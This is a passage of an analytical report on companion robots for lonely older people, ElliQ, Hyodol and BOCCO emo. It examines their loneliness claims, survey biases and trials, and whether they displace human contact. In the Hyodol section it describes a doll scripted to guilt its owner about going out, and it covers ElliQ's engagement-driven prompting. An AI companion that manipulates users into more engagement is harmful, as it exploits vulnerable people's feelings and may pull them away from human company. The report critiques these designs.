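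The company concluded that greetings build companionship. That may be true, but the tests did not randomly assign some people to fewer greetings. Because the software adapts to each user, someone who enjoys being greeted would get more greetings and would also talk more anyway. If greetings do create a habit of talking to ElliQ, the company can raise voluntary use by having it speak up more often. Unprompted use would then be weaker evidence that people wanted the conversation in the first place.

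For some users, though, being approached is the whole benefit. One beta tester said he was thrilled that somebody other than the television was talking to him: "Lost my wife, and the cat doesn't say a word". The average of 23 minutes a day is also only about 2% of waking time, and a person who otherwise speaks to nobody has plenty of time for it. However, that average could include a few people who talk to ElliQ for hours, and they are the most likely to over-engage.

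The company treats a high interaction count as a selling point. Its website compares ElliQ's 55 daily interactions with 6.3 for ChatGPT, 2.8 for Alexa and 0.3 for Siri. The comparison favors ElliQ because its count includes the interactions it starts, while the other assistants mostly wait for the user to begin. If ElliQ still starts 60% of its interactions, users start about 22 a day, which is still far more than the figures for the other assistants.

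### New York's "95% reduction in loneliness"

The best-known claim about ElliQ is in the title of a press release that the New York State Office for the Aging (NYSOFA) and Intuition Robotics issued on 1 August 2023, *NYSOFA's Rollout of AI Companion Robot ElliQ Shows 95% Reduction in Loneliness*. NYSOFA gives the robots to older residents for free. Its director, Greg Olsen, repeated the 95% figure to WAMC the following month.

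Taken literally, the claim of a 95% reduction in loneliness is extraordinary. Someone who scores 50 on the UCLA Loneliness Scale is 30 points above the minimum of 20, and cutting those 30 points by 95% would bring her down to 21.5. For the average to fall that far, nearly everyone in the programme would have to score close to the minimum.

In September 2023, Fortune wrote, much more plausibly, that 95% of users reported a reduction in loneliness. The reduction could be small for each of them, so the 95% could include someone who feels a little better at breakfast but still feels desperately lonely in the evenings.

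Broadbent and colleagues trace the 95% figure to a sample of 107 older adults who had had ElliQ for at least 30 days, so it would be about 102 people. Fortune reported that the state had delivered just over 300 of the 834 robots it planned, so the sample covered about a third of recipients. Some of the 107 had also taken part in the company's wider survey, in which ElliQ asked its users the questions. It is less clear how the others answered. The published accounts also don't mention a loneliness score from before the robots arrived, which is needed to calculate a percentage reduction.

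The 30-day rule matters because people who dislike a robot tend to give it up early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state hands out 100 robots, and within a month 40 people stop using theirs because they find the interruptions annoying or the screen too difficult. The state surveys the other 60, and 57 of them, or 95%, say they feel less lonely. The state can truthfully announce that 95% of surveyed users feel less lonely, but if none of the 40 who quit felt any better, the figure for everyone who received a robot is only 57%. The survey would also miss anyone among the 40 who felt worse than before.

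The real loss may have been much smaller. Intuition Robotics now reports that 97% of users still have ElliQ after 30 days. If New York's first users stayed at that rate, and none of those who left felt better, the 95% would fall only to 92%. That estimate would still leave out anyone who kept the robot but ignored the survey. The company's earlier survey, described in its *2022 ElliQ Impact Report*, had the same weakness. None of the respondents disagreed that ElliQ made them feel less alone, but they were 40 volunteers who had lived with it for an average of 221 days.

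The company has since improved its wording, and its website now says that 94% of people in New York's third-year evaluation "feel less lonely", with a sample size of 834. The state planned to distribute exactly 834 robots in 2023, but Hoodline, citing AP, reported that only about 750 had been placed by March 2026. The sample size may therefore be the size of the programme rather than the number of people who answered. Hoodline still used the old phrase, "reduction in loneliness", nearly three years after the press release.

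### What the 2024 paper adds

Broadbent and colleagues give the most detailed public account of a survey of ElliQ users. The company approached 278 people across 15 programmes in the United States and Canada, and 173 answered. On average, they had registered more than nine months earlier. Of the respondents, 80% agreed that ElliQ's presence eased their loneliness, 74% rated their quality of life as better or much better since it arrived, and 56% said it helped them connect to other people.

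The people who responded had used ElliQ on more days than those who did not, so they were probably more satisfied too. The share of all 278 people the company approached who felt less lonely could be anywhere from about 50%, if none of the 105 who did not respond felt less lonely, to about 87%, if all of them did. Even 50% would be a respectable result for a tabletop device.

However, the question covered only whether people felt less lonely "when the robot was with them", which is narrower than the headline. The answers reveal little about the rest of the day, or about what would happen if the robot broke. PARO calmed residents in filmed sessions but had no detectable effect on the fortnightly questionnaire, and ElliQ's effect could be similarly limited to the time people spend with it. People who regard ElliQ as a friend may also hesitate to tell it that it hasn't helped. The researchers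 chose the CoBot-I-7, a seven-question survey, because they considered the alternatives too complex for users. They acknowledge possible response bias and call for randomised trials with validated measures.

The study had no control group, although Demaitre (2024) reported in a press article, *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics' ElliQ provides companionship*, that it had randomised controls. Elizabeth Broadbent, a health psychologist at the University of Auckland, told Demaitre that the company had primarily run the study and that the next step would be a randomised trial, with half the participants using ElliQ and half using something else.

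### A randomised trial without public results

Such a trial had already taken place, although it did not compare ElliQ with another device. *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness*, registered as NCT03972787, began in March 2019. Baycrest, a Toronto care centre for older people, worked on it with the Jewish Senior Living Group in San Francisco. Participants were at least 70, lived alone and had little daily contact with technology. Half received ElliQ immediately for eight weeks, and the other half waited eight weeks before receiving it. The main outcome was the change in score on the full UCLA Loneliness Scale.

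The design would answer several objections to the surveys. The researchers measured loneliness beforehand, and the waiting group would show how much people's loneliness changed without a robot. The first group gave ElliQ back after eight weeks and returned for another assessment about nine weeks later, so the researchers could have seen whether people felt worse without it. Feeling worse would be one sign of dependence, and Liang's team saw depressive symptoms rise after collecting PARO.

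Baycrest lists the trial as complete but has posted no results in the registry, and it last updated the record about five years ago. The trial enrolled 54 people instead of the planned 100, possibly because the pandemic began a year into the study. With about 27 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting only a large effect, roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. PARO's effect on how much residents looked at it was smaller than that. Because the results are unpublished, the only known randomised test of whether ElliQ reduces loneliness has not informed any of the decisions to buy it. Small studies go unpublished for many reasons, so the missing results are not evidence that ElliQ fails.

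### The company's safeguards

Intuition Robotics has a considered defence against the charge that ElliQ exploits lonely people. It designed the robot to look like a lamp rather than a person, and Skuler described the company's policy to Wessling as "the opposite of the Turing test". ElliQ keeps reminding users that it is an AI, often with a joke, such as replying that it eats only electricity when someone asks about food. When a user says she is lonely, it acknowledges the feeling and recommends that she call a loved one.

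Oitzman and Demaitre reported in January 2026 that relatives and clinicians can recommend a goal, but that ElliQ needs the user's consent before adopting it. They also described three layers of protection against harmful replies. The language models have their own filters, a second model intercepts medical advice and checks for signs of a mental health crisis, and a final set of fixed rules keeps ElliQ supportive and recognisably a machine. Because these layers guard against individual bad replies, they would not necessarily catch a series of pleasant conversations that together replace a friendship.

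The company's code of ethics addresses that risk more directly. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) prints the code in full and analyses it. The code commits ElliQ to promoting contact between the user and other people and to limiting how many interactions it starts each day, and it rules out using the relationship to sell things. The paper is an August 2026 preprint led by a researcher at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. Skuler and the company's product lead are among its seven authors, so it is not an independent audit, and it examines documents rather than the robot's behaviour in people's homes.

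It still gives a standard for judging the company. Berlinger and colleagues take the limit on overtures to imply that it is ethically unsound for metrics and marketing to put interaction with an AI above interaction with people. They recommend that companion robots limit the time users spend with them, to avoid overdependence. They also note that gerontologists criticise the use of engagement alone as a measure of benefit. The company's website cites 55 daily interactions, which is hard to reconcile with these views.

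The daily limit on conversations ElliQ starts may be loose. Sixty per cent of 45 interactions is 27, so if both figures held together, ElliQ was starting a conversation about every 36 minutes of a 16-hour day. If the limit allows this as an average, it must be higher still for some users. The company has not disclosed the number. Limiting how often ElliQ starts conversations is still sensible, because users remain free to talk as much as they like. Cutting off a conversation the user had started would be much harder to justify.

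Health professionals can also set some goals, such as medication instructions and appointment reminders, if the user connects ElliQ to them, according to Berlinger and colleagues. That is reasonable for medicine, but it is an exception to the claim that nobody imposes goals on the user.

Users reminded that ElliQ is a machine may still feel loved by it, as the Florida study of robotic cats suggests. Skuler told Oitzman and Demaitre that users see ElliQ as something between a therapist and a spouse. The prompt to call a loved one may be more useful than these reminders because it could lead to real contact. The published figures count conversations with the robot but don't include a count of calls or visits. The only figure they give on contact with others is the 56% who agreed that the robot helped them connect.

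### Public money and human visits

The first Washington State pilot gave ElliQ free for a year to 20 older people in rural areas. In April 2026 the state authorised a statewide reimbursement code for ElliQ under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, as Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics* reported. Open Minds' *Washington State Medicaid Community First Choice Offers ElliQ AI Smart Care Device* reports that the robot is available to people who receive long-term care at home through either of two Medicaid programmes. According to On the Margins' *Washington Medicaid creates statewide billing code for ElliQ robot* (2026), care providers can now bill for ElliQ routinely instead of relying on a pilot.

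This could bring ElliQ to many people who could never afford it. It also puts the robot in the same system as care workers' visits, which makes it easier for a manager to regard a client with a robot as already cared for. The danger is greatest where the state has authorised visits but cannot find anyone to make them. A robot may be much better than nothing for those clients, but it may also make the missing visits seem less urgent.

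Skuler's sales argument shows how easily this could happen. He told Oitzman and Demaitre that the best health care providers take pride in contacting patients once a month, much like a nurse calling to see how someone is, and added, "We do it 45 times a day." This comparison counts an exchange with a robot as equal to a call from a nurse. A funder who accepts it will conclude that the robot provides far more contact.

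The case for public funding often rests on a shortage of carers. *Post-COVID-19 Smart Device Specifications in U.S. Medicaid Section 1915(c) Waiver Coverage*, a 2026 conference poster with a co-author from Intuition Robotics, presents smart devices as a way to ease that shortage, especially in rural regions. The argument is reasonable if the older person would otherwise be alone. Researchers at the University of Melbourne warned that programmes like New York's risk replacing human contact, but accepted that some older people could benefit. Broadbent and colleagues found ElliQ most suitable for people who live alone and are not socially active, and those people have the fewest visits for a robot to replace.

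No published figures show whether any agency has cut a client's visits because the client has ElliQ. The evidence that the company offered in Washington does not address the question. In its release about the Medicaid decision, Intuition Robotics reported "sustained engagement" because pilot participants averaged 145 health-related and 130 wellness-related activities a year, or about three activities every four days. These may have been worthwhile, but an activity count does not measure loneliness or human contact. Olsen compared New York's $1.4 million with the nearly $7 billion that he said social isolation costs Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. That comparison is relevant only if ElliQ reduces isolation, which reports of feeling less lonely cannot establish.

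ElliQ could also lead to more human contact. It can alert relatives and clinicians to changes in sleep, mood or daily activity, and one alert that leads to a visit may help more than many conversations with the robot. A carer's app lets families follow engagement and set goals. The company says this frees them to spend better time together, though it may also reassure them so that they ring less often. New York does at least screen recipients. Mary Reedy of the Dutchess County Office for the Aging told WAMC that people are assessed to see whether they are a good match before a robot goes to their home.

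### The programme and the company in 2026

New York, which also has a law on AI companions, still offers ElliQ free through its county agencies for older people. Recipients need reliable Wi-Fi, and the robot speaks only English, which excludes some of the state's most isolated residents. Hoodline cites an AP count of roughly 750 robots placed out of about 900, but also local reports that all 900 or so are in use, with waiting lists.

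Private buyers pay $250 plus $60 a month, according to AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*. That monthly fee is twice what Fry reported in 2023. Skuler told Wessling in September 2025 that ElliQ was in thousands of homes.

In 2020 the company was working with carmakers on the software behind ElliQ, and by December 2026 it was offering its "Emotional AI" on its website to makers of other robots, vehicles and home devices. It advertises, among other things, its knowledge of what makes people "continue engaging with AI over time". Whatever reward and daily limit it has chosen for ElliQ could therefore end up in machines that no state agency has reviewed.

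## Hyodol, a talking doll written to need its owner

Hyodol, a South Korean talking doll, greets its owner by saying that it waited for her all day and asking to come along next time. The greeting makes the doll's engagement goal clear to its owner, whereas Intuition Robotics has not published ElliQ's reward. The head of Hyodol's company wrote the greeting herself, so the doll did not need a learning algorithm to produce it.

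### How Hyodol works

Hyodol is a soft doll about 50 cm tall that plays a seven-year-old grandchild. It talks partly from scripts and partly through ChatGPT, and it responds when someone pats it or holds its hand. Twice a day, it asks about mood, pain, sleep, meals and medicine (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots*). Users can also chat freely with it or choose songs, quizzes, exercises and readings from the Bible or Buddhist scripture.

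With the user's consent, welfare workers receive some of these records. The user can also call for help by holding the doll's hand for more than three seconds, which sends a message to a guardian or official, according to Smart City Korea's *Delivered AI companion robot (Hyodol) to households living alone in Jangam-dong, Uijeongbu-si*. Aju Daily reports that the doll also sends an alert after 24 hours without movement. In 2024, more than 3,920 South Koreans died alone and were not found for some time.

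*In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly*, an AFP report published in The Star in June 2026, gives the company's figure of around 14,500 dolls in use, including privately owned dolls and those in nursing homes. *7살 손주 '효돌이'로 돌봄 주고받는 쌍방향 소통* (구, 2026), published the same month, puts the number at about 500 across 185 local governments. The lower figure is hard to believe because one study of Hyodol covered about 1,230 users.

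Hyodol has several rivals. Chorong is also a talking stuffed doll, and 124 local governments use it, according to 구 (2026) in *‘말벗 AI’에 의존하는 노인들… “챗봇 넘어 진짜 돌봄 로봇 필요*. Dasom looks more like a small robot and has a screen for videos.

Welfare services that use the doll for monitoring also have a reason to want people to talk to it, because a silent user leaves gaps in the record. Jung, Lee and colleagues trained a model to detect depression from the doll's records, including how often people chatted with it and patted it. In a test on 45 users, the model identified nine of the ten whose depression needed a referral, but it also flagged 28 of the other 35. A false alarm may at least lead someone to call a lonely person, but false alarms at this rate would overwhelm a welfare office.

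### An engagement goal without an algorithm

In one of the first scripts by Kim Ji-hee, the company's head, the doll greets a user coming home with "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day", then asks her to take it along next time. At other times it asks her to pat its head, hold its hand or share a snack, although it cannot eat.

Each of these lines prompts the user to interact with the doll, so together they amount to an engagement goal even if nobody at the company ever set a target for use. Some companion chatbots use farewell tactics to delay a goodbye, whereas Hyodol's greeting comes after an outing and could discourage the next one. A user who has spent the afternoon with a friend comes home to hear that a child was waiting for her the whole time. The next time she plans to go out, she may think of that child and stay in, or come home early.

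A scripted doll is in some ways safer than one that learns from a reward. It cannot learn by trial and error which pleas keep a particular user at home, and a welfare office could read the script and ask for changes. But the script doesn't adapt to how people react. The same greeting may amuse a sociable user, who still goes out the next day, but make an anxious one feel guilty. The addition of ChatGPT makes the doll harder to check, since a language model playing a needy child can produce pleas that aren't in the script.

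Some of the doll's requests have a practical use. *Local municipalities use AI robots to improve care for elderly* (Bahk, 2022) quotes a reminder in which the doll tells a 74-year-old woman to take her medicine after lunch and then hold its hands. The hands contain sensors, so this probably lets the doll record that she has taken it. The request to go out with her has no such function, though taking the doll out could start a conversation. *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups* (Lee, Baek and Park, 2026) found that users often introduced Hyodol to relatives, neighbours and staff.

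No published study compares Hyodol with and without the needy lines, so their effect on outings is unknown. If the first dolls already used these lines, the lines did not keep people interested for long. *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2024) analysed logs from 64 older people who had the doll between 2017 and 2019, before it used ChatGPT. Use declined steadily in every group over 60 days. Among the 51 people who interacted with the doll less, most of the decline came within the first three weeks.

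### Why the maker wanted the doll to need people

Kim made the doll dependent on purpose. She told AFP that many older Koreans spent their lives in gruelling work to provide for their families, and feel "a profound sense of emptiness" once they think nobody needs them. In *S. Korea Turns to AI Dolls To Keep Older People Company*, she described the character as "a child who cannot survive without grandmother". As a grandchild, the doll gives the user someone to look after. Rules on simulated relatives cover this role.

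There is a serious reason to write a doll that needs its owner. Isolated older people spend much of their time receiving things, such as meals, pills and visits, and have few chances to give anything. Many Hyodol users take the chance to care for the doll, and some knit clothes for it or tuck it in at night. *AI Robots and Dolls for Elderly Care* (Imsuk Jung and Kukjin Kim, 2026) draws on interviews that a researcher named Song published in 2022 with seven users who lived alone. One, a woman of 69, cut up an old dress so that she and the doll could match. Another, a man of 80, put a wool hat on the doll before taking it out in the cold. Caring for the doll may be a real improvement for someone who has little to do and nobody to do it for.

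A real child grows up and has other people to care for her, but for as long as Hyodol works, it will keep telling its owner that it waited all day. *Dual impacts of anthropomorphic relationships with companion robots at home* (Yoon, Lee and Sohn, 2026), which draws on interviews with users who lived alone, reports excessive dependence, frustration and anxiety about mutual care, but also emotional support, more social engagement and greater autonomy.

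The woman with the matching dress felt uneasy about leaving the doll at home, as if it "wanted to come along". Imsuk Jung and Kukjin Kim interpret this as projecting a wish onto the doll. But she may have taken the doll's words literally, since its greeting includes a request to come along.

Kim's reason justifies a doll written to say it enjoys a hat or a song. It is a much weaker defence of a doll that complains when its owner has been out, because people can feel needed at home without feeling guilty when they go out. The doll could greet her just as warmly by asking whom she had met.

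### What users say

Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old in Yongin, told AFP that she prefers Hyodol to people. She had been through a difficult divorce, worked for years as a hairdresser and single mother, and become severely depressed after back surgery. "When I'm with Hyodol, I never get hurt," she said. She also told Ma and Van Trieste that the doll is better than her daughter, who lives far away and has health problems of her own. Kim wanted the doll to love its users unconditionally, and few daughters or neighbours can offer that. The doll may have lifted Bang's mood while making people, who sometimes hurt each other, seem less worth the trouble.

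The Korea Herald's *Can AI robots replace family?* (2026) describes how Kim Choong-ki benefited from Hyodol and was distressed by its absence. Kim, who is in his sixties, lost his business in the Asian financial crisis and was homeless for a time. At first the doll's nagging annoyed him, but then he began to get up earlier, go for walks and exercise again. When it broke down and was away for a month for repairs, he "felt so empty" and just waited for it to come back.

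Kim's distress during the repair suggests that he depends on the doll, but he says it added to his activities rather than replacing them. A welfare worker should therefore ask about both the distress and the activities. If she heard only about the distress, she might take away a doll that gets him out of the house.

One of Song's participants, a 74-year-old woman estranged from her child, felt "empty and fearful" while her doll was away for repair. Part of her fear was of facing an emergency alone. A temporary alarm button would have addressed that fear, but probably not her feeling of emptiness.

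Jin Deok-soon received Hyodol for a three-month trial at a welfare centre and could not bear to give it back. Her daughter recently died, her mother is in a nursing home, and without the doll she feels bored and lonely. Centres that lend out dolls should decide in advance what to do when someone wants to keep one.

Yoon Jae-duk's case comes closest to the robot displacing human company. He has lived alone for 45 years and has a history of schizophrenia. His conversations with people at senior centres rarely last long, so he wants to hurry home and talk to Dasom, which he can tell about everything that is difficult in his life. If he leaves early for that reason, the robot reduces his time with people. But he may always have left early, and before Dasom he had no one to talk to at home. He also says he now needs much less medication, but after two years many other things could explain that.

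Other users described having little company apart from their robots. Kim Young-bun, 79, told AFP that she used to go so long without talking that her mouth "almost felt stale". Ahn So-hyun, a 72-year-old with very poor sight, said that most days she speaks to no one except Chorong.

People like these know best how they feel, as when Kim Choong-ki says his home seemed empty. They are less reliable on whether the robot caused a change, because they cannot know how they would have fared without it. Kim might have started walking again anyway, once a welfare centre had taken an interest in him.

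A handful of interviews can't show how common any of this is. The Korea Herald met four users, all through welfare programmes, and people who had stopped using the doll would have been less likely to be included. Some of Song's interviewees did describe disliking the doll at first. One woman "felt miserable" at the prospect of having one, and a man called it "parrot-like". He and another man who had disliked it later warmed to it.

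### What the outcome studies found

The largest study is the company's own, with about 1,230 older people living alone. Park Jae-seop, a psychiatrist at Yongin Severance Hospital, told The Korea Herald that the share at high risk of depression fell by 35.7% after people received the doll. The share with high-risk loneliness fell by 24.7%. The newspaper describes a before-and-after comparison of the same users and mentions no group without a doll. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Companion Robot Hyodol Caring for Elderly Living Alone* reports that in an earlier survey of 42 users, the average depression score fell from 5.76 to 4.69 out of 15 over six months.

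With support from Hyodol's maker, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 278 users in rural and medically underserved areas, with an average age of 81, for *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*. Over about six months, the average score on the UCLA Loneliness Scale fell from 44.0 to 41.3. The average depression score fell from 6.69 to 5.05 out of 15, and the number of people at high risk fell by 45%, from 92 to 51. A person whose score drops from 10 to 9 leaves the high-risk group while feeling much the same, so the 45% fall can make the improvement look much larger than the 1.6-point fall in the average score does.

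Several things other than the doll could have reduced the participants' loneliness. They started receiving home care at about the same time, and psychological researchers interviewed and counselled them by video. The first survey ran from December to March and the second from July to November, so the study compared winter with summer and autumn. The researchers also selected people who had agreed to receive mental health care. People often seek help when they feel at their worst, and many then improve regardless of treatment (regression to the mean).

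To isolate the doll's effect, the researchers would have needed a similar group who started home care the same winter without a doll. They could then have subtracted the change in that group from the change in the doll group, a calculation called difference-in-differences. Loneliness fell by 2.7 points among people with the doll, so the doll would account for only 0.7 points if loneliness in the comparison group had fallen by 2, and for 3.7 if it had risen by 1. Jung, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group, and that the season and the home care may have affected the results.

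Their data also seem to support more engagement. Depression scores fell by 4.74 points among the 21 people who most often started a free chat with the doll, and by 1.03 among the 22 who did so least. But people may talk more as their mood improves, so the chats could be a result of recovery rather than its cause. No other measure of use, such as patting the doll or playing its quizzes, showed a significant link. Among the 14 people clinicians had diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms, neither depression nor loneliness changed significantly, though an effect could easily go undetected in such a small group.

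Lee, Baek and Park followed 12 regular users for eight months and found a different pattern. Four were older adults, four were men aged 57 to 63, and four had disabilities. Loneliness fell modestly in some of the older and disabled people who talked to the doll a moderate amount. Several of the men talked to it a great deal, one of them about 20 times a day, and their loneliness stayed the same or rose. The researchers conclude that frequent interaction does not reliably indicate benefit. With four people in each group, they could not tell whether talking to the doll made the men lonelier or whether the loneliest men talked more.

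The few studies with control groups are more informative. In one, published in 2024, 69 people with cognitive decline used Hyodol for six weeks. Depression fell in those with very mild impairment compared with similar people in a control group, and cognitive scores improved in those with mild impairment. People with moderate impairment did not improve significantly. The researchers looked at health, depression and cognition, but not loneliness, in three groups, which makes nine comparisons. If the doll did nothing and the tests were independent, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one significant result.

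The best evidence on loneliness comes from *Effectiveness of AI Care Robots in Reducing Social Isolation, Loneliness, and Depression* (July 2026). According to *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, the study followed 60 older people who lived alone, 30 with an AI care robot and 30 without, for two months. Changes in social isolation, loneliness and depression differed significantly between the two groups, all in favour of the robot group. In interviews, users attributed this to company, a restored routine and more confidence in their own abilities.

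This design controls for seasonal effects and regression to the mean, provided the groups were similar at the start. The review does not report whether the researchers assigned people at random, how large the effects were, or which robot they used. The people without a robot also knew they had not received one, which may have affected their answers.

The same review describes a less favourable study of Hyodol, in which loneliness and depression fell in some groups of users, but not significantly. *Effects of Social Care Robots on Depression and Psychosocial Well-being*, a systematic review, found short-term reductions in depression across social robots, but several studies reported that the effects diminished over time. A two-month trial could end too early to detect this.

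### Whether families visit less

Oh Sun-hwa, the nurse who recommended Hyodol to Bang, says she has seen it significantly ease depression in older people living alone. She also worries that relatives may visit less if they feel a device is caring for their parents. She told Ma and Van Trieste that people matter more in the end, and that robots and people should complement each other.

Her worry is plausible in South Korea because Hyodol's design draws on *hyo*, the duty of children to care for their parents. Imsuk Jung and Kukjin Kim argue that the design may make it normal to automate that duty and release relatives from it, but they offer no data on whether this happens.

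None of the Hyodol studies reports how often relatives visited before and after the doll arrived. Judging by the interviews, some families seem to have already had little contact. Ahn's children live their own lives and cannot visit often, and Jin's are often too busy. The doll is very unlikely to have caused the lack of visits in these families, but losing even one of the few that remain would matter a great deal.

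Families may also visit less because the older person stops asking them to. Someone who feels, like Bang, that the doll is better than her daughter has less reason to call her. The daughter might then visit less without deciding that the doll is enough.

A 77-year-old woman in Song's study became violently ill one night after eating spoiled food. She pressed Hyodol's hand, and her daughter rushed over from another city. The daughter had also recorded a message telling her mother not to go out, which the doll played in cold weather. The woman grew fond of the doll after hearing it. A recording like this lets a mother hear her daughter's voice at home, but it could also replace a call.

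The July 2026 trial comes closest to testing whether the robot displaces human contact. Social isolation improved in the group with robots compared with the group without. If the trial's measure counted contacts with people, this is evidence against displacement, at least in the short run. But two months may be too short for a family to change its habits.

Care services could also withdraw. Semafor's *ChatGPT-powered dolls are becoming caregivers in South Korea* (2025) describes the dolls as a first line of defence for care workers who cannot be with every client all day. A presidential committee has warned that South Korea could be short of 990,000 care workers by 2043, and the health ministry is planning a national programme that would include companion robots. Hyodol asks its users every day about their sleep, meals and pain. Asking about visits could show whether relatives and care workers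 are coming less often, but Jung, Lee and colleagues do not list visits among the routine questions.

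## The Tokyo trial of BOCCO emo, which counted contact with people

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, Murayama and Takase tested the robot BOCCO emo in a randomised trial in Tokyo with lonely older people who lived alone. After four weeks, people with the robot were somewhat less lonely than people without it, and they saw and phoned friends and relatives about as often as before. However, the trial was too small to rule out a meaningful loss of contact.

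### How the robot and its operators worked

Participants told BOCCO emo about their day, their thoughts or their worries. The robot sent each voice message to a trained operator, who wrote a reply for it to speak. Operators worked in shifts, day and night, so several of them might answer the same participant in one week. Relatives could also type messages on a smartphone for the robot to read out.

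Other messages were automatic. Every morning and evening the robot offered something like a quiz or a small task, and an operator replied to whatever the participant said. The robot also gave reminders about medicine, meals and appointments. These scheduled messages gave the service a modest engagement goal of prompting people to talk at least twice a day.

Participants averaged 5.5 exchanges a day, each a single back-and-forth with the robot. The median was 4.1, and individual averages ranged from 1 to 18. The average is close to ElliQ's in spring 2020 and a tenth of what Intuition Robotics now advertises, although the two services may count interactions differently.

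### Loneliness fell by about three points

Murayama and Takase recruited people through flyers inviting them to talk with a robot every day and through referrals from local welfare bodies. Participants had to be at least 65, live alone, have no cognitive or physical impairment, and score 6 or more on a three-question loneliness scale that runs from 3 to 12. This cutoff is low, because someone who gives the second-lowest answer to every question scores 6. Only three of the 76 volunteers scored below it.

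The researchers randomly assigned 36 people to have the robot for four weeks. The other 37 received no service during that time but could have the robot afterwards. The analysis covers the 68 people who completed both questionnaires, 34 in each group. Their average age was 82.

The last column of the table gives the difference between the two groups' changes (the difference-in-difference). The 95% confidence interval beside it is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data.

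| Outcome | Robot group, before and after | Comparison group, before and after | Difference-in-difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (20–80) | 41.2, 37.4 | 39.3, 38.9 | −3.1 (−5.9 to −0.4) |
| Psychological well-being (0–25) | 14.5, 16.6 | 14.6, 14.9 | 1.9 (0.1 to 3.7) |
| Depression (0–24) | 16.6, 14.6 | 16.6, 15.9 | −1.3 (−3.3 to 0.7) |
| Frequency of laughter (1–8) | 5.3, 5.8 | 5.2, 5.2 | 0.5 (−0.2 to 1.1) |
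| Contacts with people per month | 36.6, 36.8 | 37.3, 37.4 | 0.1 (−7.6 to 7.8) |

A fall of 3.1 points on the UCLA Loneliness Scale is about the same as moving three of the 20 answers by one step, for example from "sometimes" to "rarely". The researchers planned the trial around a difference of 7 points, which they judged meaningful and which was the effect of PARO in the Auckland trial. Even the most favourable end of the interval, 5.9 points, is below that. The robot service probably reduced loneliness, but only modestly.

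The evidence on mood is weaker. Well-being improved, but it was one of seven secondary outcomes and only just reached statistical significance, so the result could easily be due to chance. Depression fell slightly more in the robot group, but the confidence interval is also consistent with no effect.

### What the contact result means

To measure contact, the questionnaire asked participants how often they met friends or neighbours and how often they contacted them by phone, email or fax. It asked the same two questions about relatives. The researchers converted the answers into a monthly total. Participants started with about 37 contacts a month, or slightly more than one a day.

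The robot changed this total by an estimated 0.1 contacts a month, which is practically nothing. The trial found no sign of displacement. If the robot had halved people's contacts, a trial of this size would almost certainly have detected it.

The trial could have missed a smaller loss. The lower end of the interval is a loss of 7.6 contacts a month, about a fifth of the starting total. For one participant, that could mean losing a weekly phone call from her daughter and most of her weekly coffees with a neighbour. The upper end is a gain of about the same size, which would support the hypothesis that robots lead people back to human company. The trial cannot rule out either extreme, though effects near zero fit the data better.

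The interval is wide because the change in contacts varied a lot from person to person. The standard deviation of the change was 17.5 contacts in the robot group and 14.0 in the comparison group. With 34 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(17.5²/34 + 14.0²/34), or about 3.8 contacts, and the interval extends roughly twice that far on either side of the estimate. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't establish that contact stayed the same.

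An average near zero could also result from opposite effects on different people. If the robot increased some participants' contact with people and reduced others', the changes would vary more in the robot group. They did vary slightly more, but chance could easily explain the difference.

Some participants described more contact with people. An 84-year-old woman introduced BOCCO emo to her friends, and it became something to talk about. An 89-year-old woman enjoyed talking with her daughter and grandchildren through it. Murayama and Takase conclude that the robot led to more frequent social interaction, but their count of contact with people shows no increase, and only 5 of the 42 comments they coded were about social interaction.

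The count is also crude. A long lunch and a two-line email each count as one contact, and someone who goes from three visits a week to two can give the same answer, "2–3 times a week". The questions don't specify whether to count family messages sent through the robot. If a daughter typed messages instead of phoning, and her mother counted them, the total would stay the same even though the two spoke less. The count excluded care workers' visits, so the trial could not test whether care services withdraw.

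According to the paper's limitations section, the study did not collect data on the frequency of contact, but the results include that count. The limitations statement is probably a mistake, because the researchers used the same four questions again in a later analysis.

### People with little contact before the robot arrived

In that later analysis, *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, Murayama and Takase (2026) examined who benefited most. They combined the original robot group with people from the comparison group who received the robot after their wait, 67 people in all, and grouped them by how often they had contact with others beforehand: at least four times a week, one to three times a week, or less than once a week. For each step towards less contact, loneliness fell by a further 2.1 points while people had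 the robot.

This supports giving robots first to the most isolated people, who stand to benefit most and have the fewest contacts that a robot could displace. But the result only just reached statistical significance, Murayama and Takase did not correct for the number of characteristics they tested, and the second batch of users had no comparison group. They treat the finding as a hypothesis for future trials. Their participants averaged 37 contacts a month, so few can have resembled the Hyodol and Chorong users who speak to nobody on most days.

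The combined data also suggest that the benefit was smaller in the group that waited for the robot. Loneliness fell by an average of 2.6 points across all 67 people and by 3.7 in the group that had the robot first, so it must have fallen by only about 1.5 in the group that waited. The paper's statistical model shows the opposite, with less improvement in the group that had the robot first. The researchers describe this result as difficult to explain. Adjusting for other characteristics might account for such a large reversal, but the researchers may also have mislabelled the two groups in the model.

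The 2026 paper does not report whether contact with people changed when the second group received the robot. Those figures would add 33 people to the evidence on whether robots displace such contact.

### Other limits of the trial

Participants knew whether they had a robot, and the comparison group received nothing in place of one. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of the robot from the effect of regular attention. A weekly phone call from a volunteer might have reduced loneliness just as much.

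SECOM, one of the two companies that provided the service, paid for the trial, and Murayama has received funding from it. SECOM staff handed out the questionnaires when they delivered and collected the robot. Participants who liked the staff might have answered more favorably, although they filled in the forms themselves and the researchers asked them to be honest. The company had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish, and the analysts did not know which group was which.

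Women made up 94% of the participants, and all four men were in the robot group. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about older men living alone, who talk with others far less than older women living alone, according to the Japanese survey described earlier.

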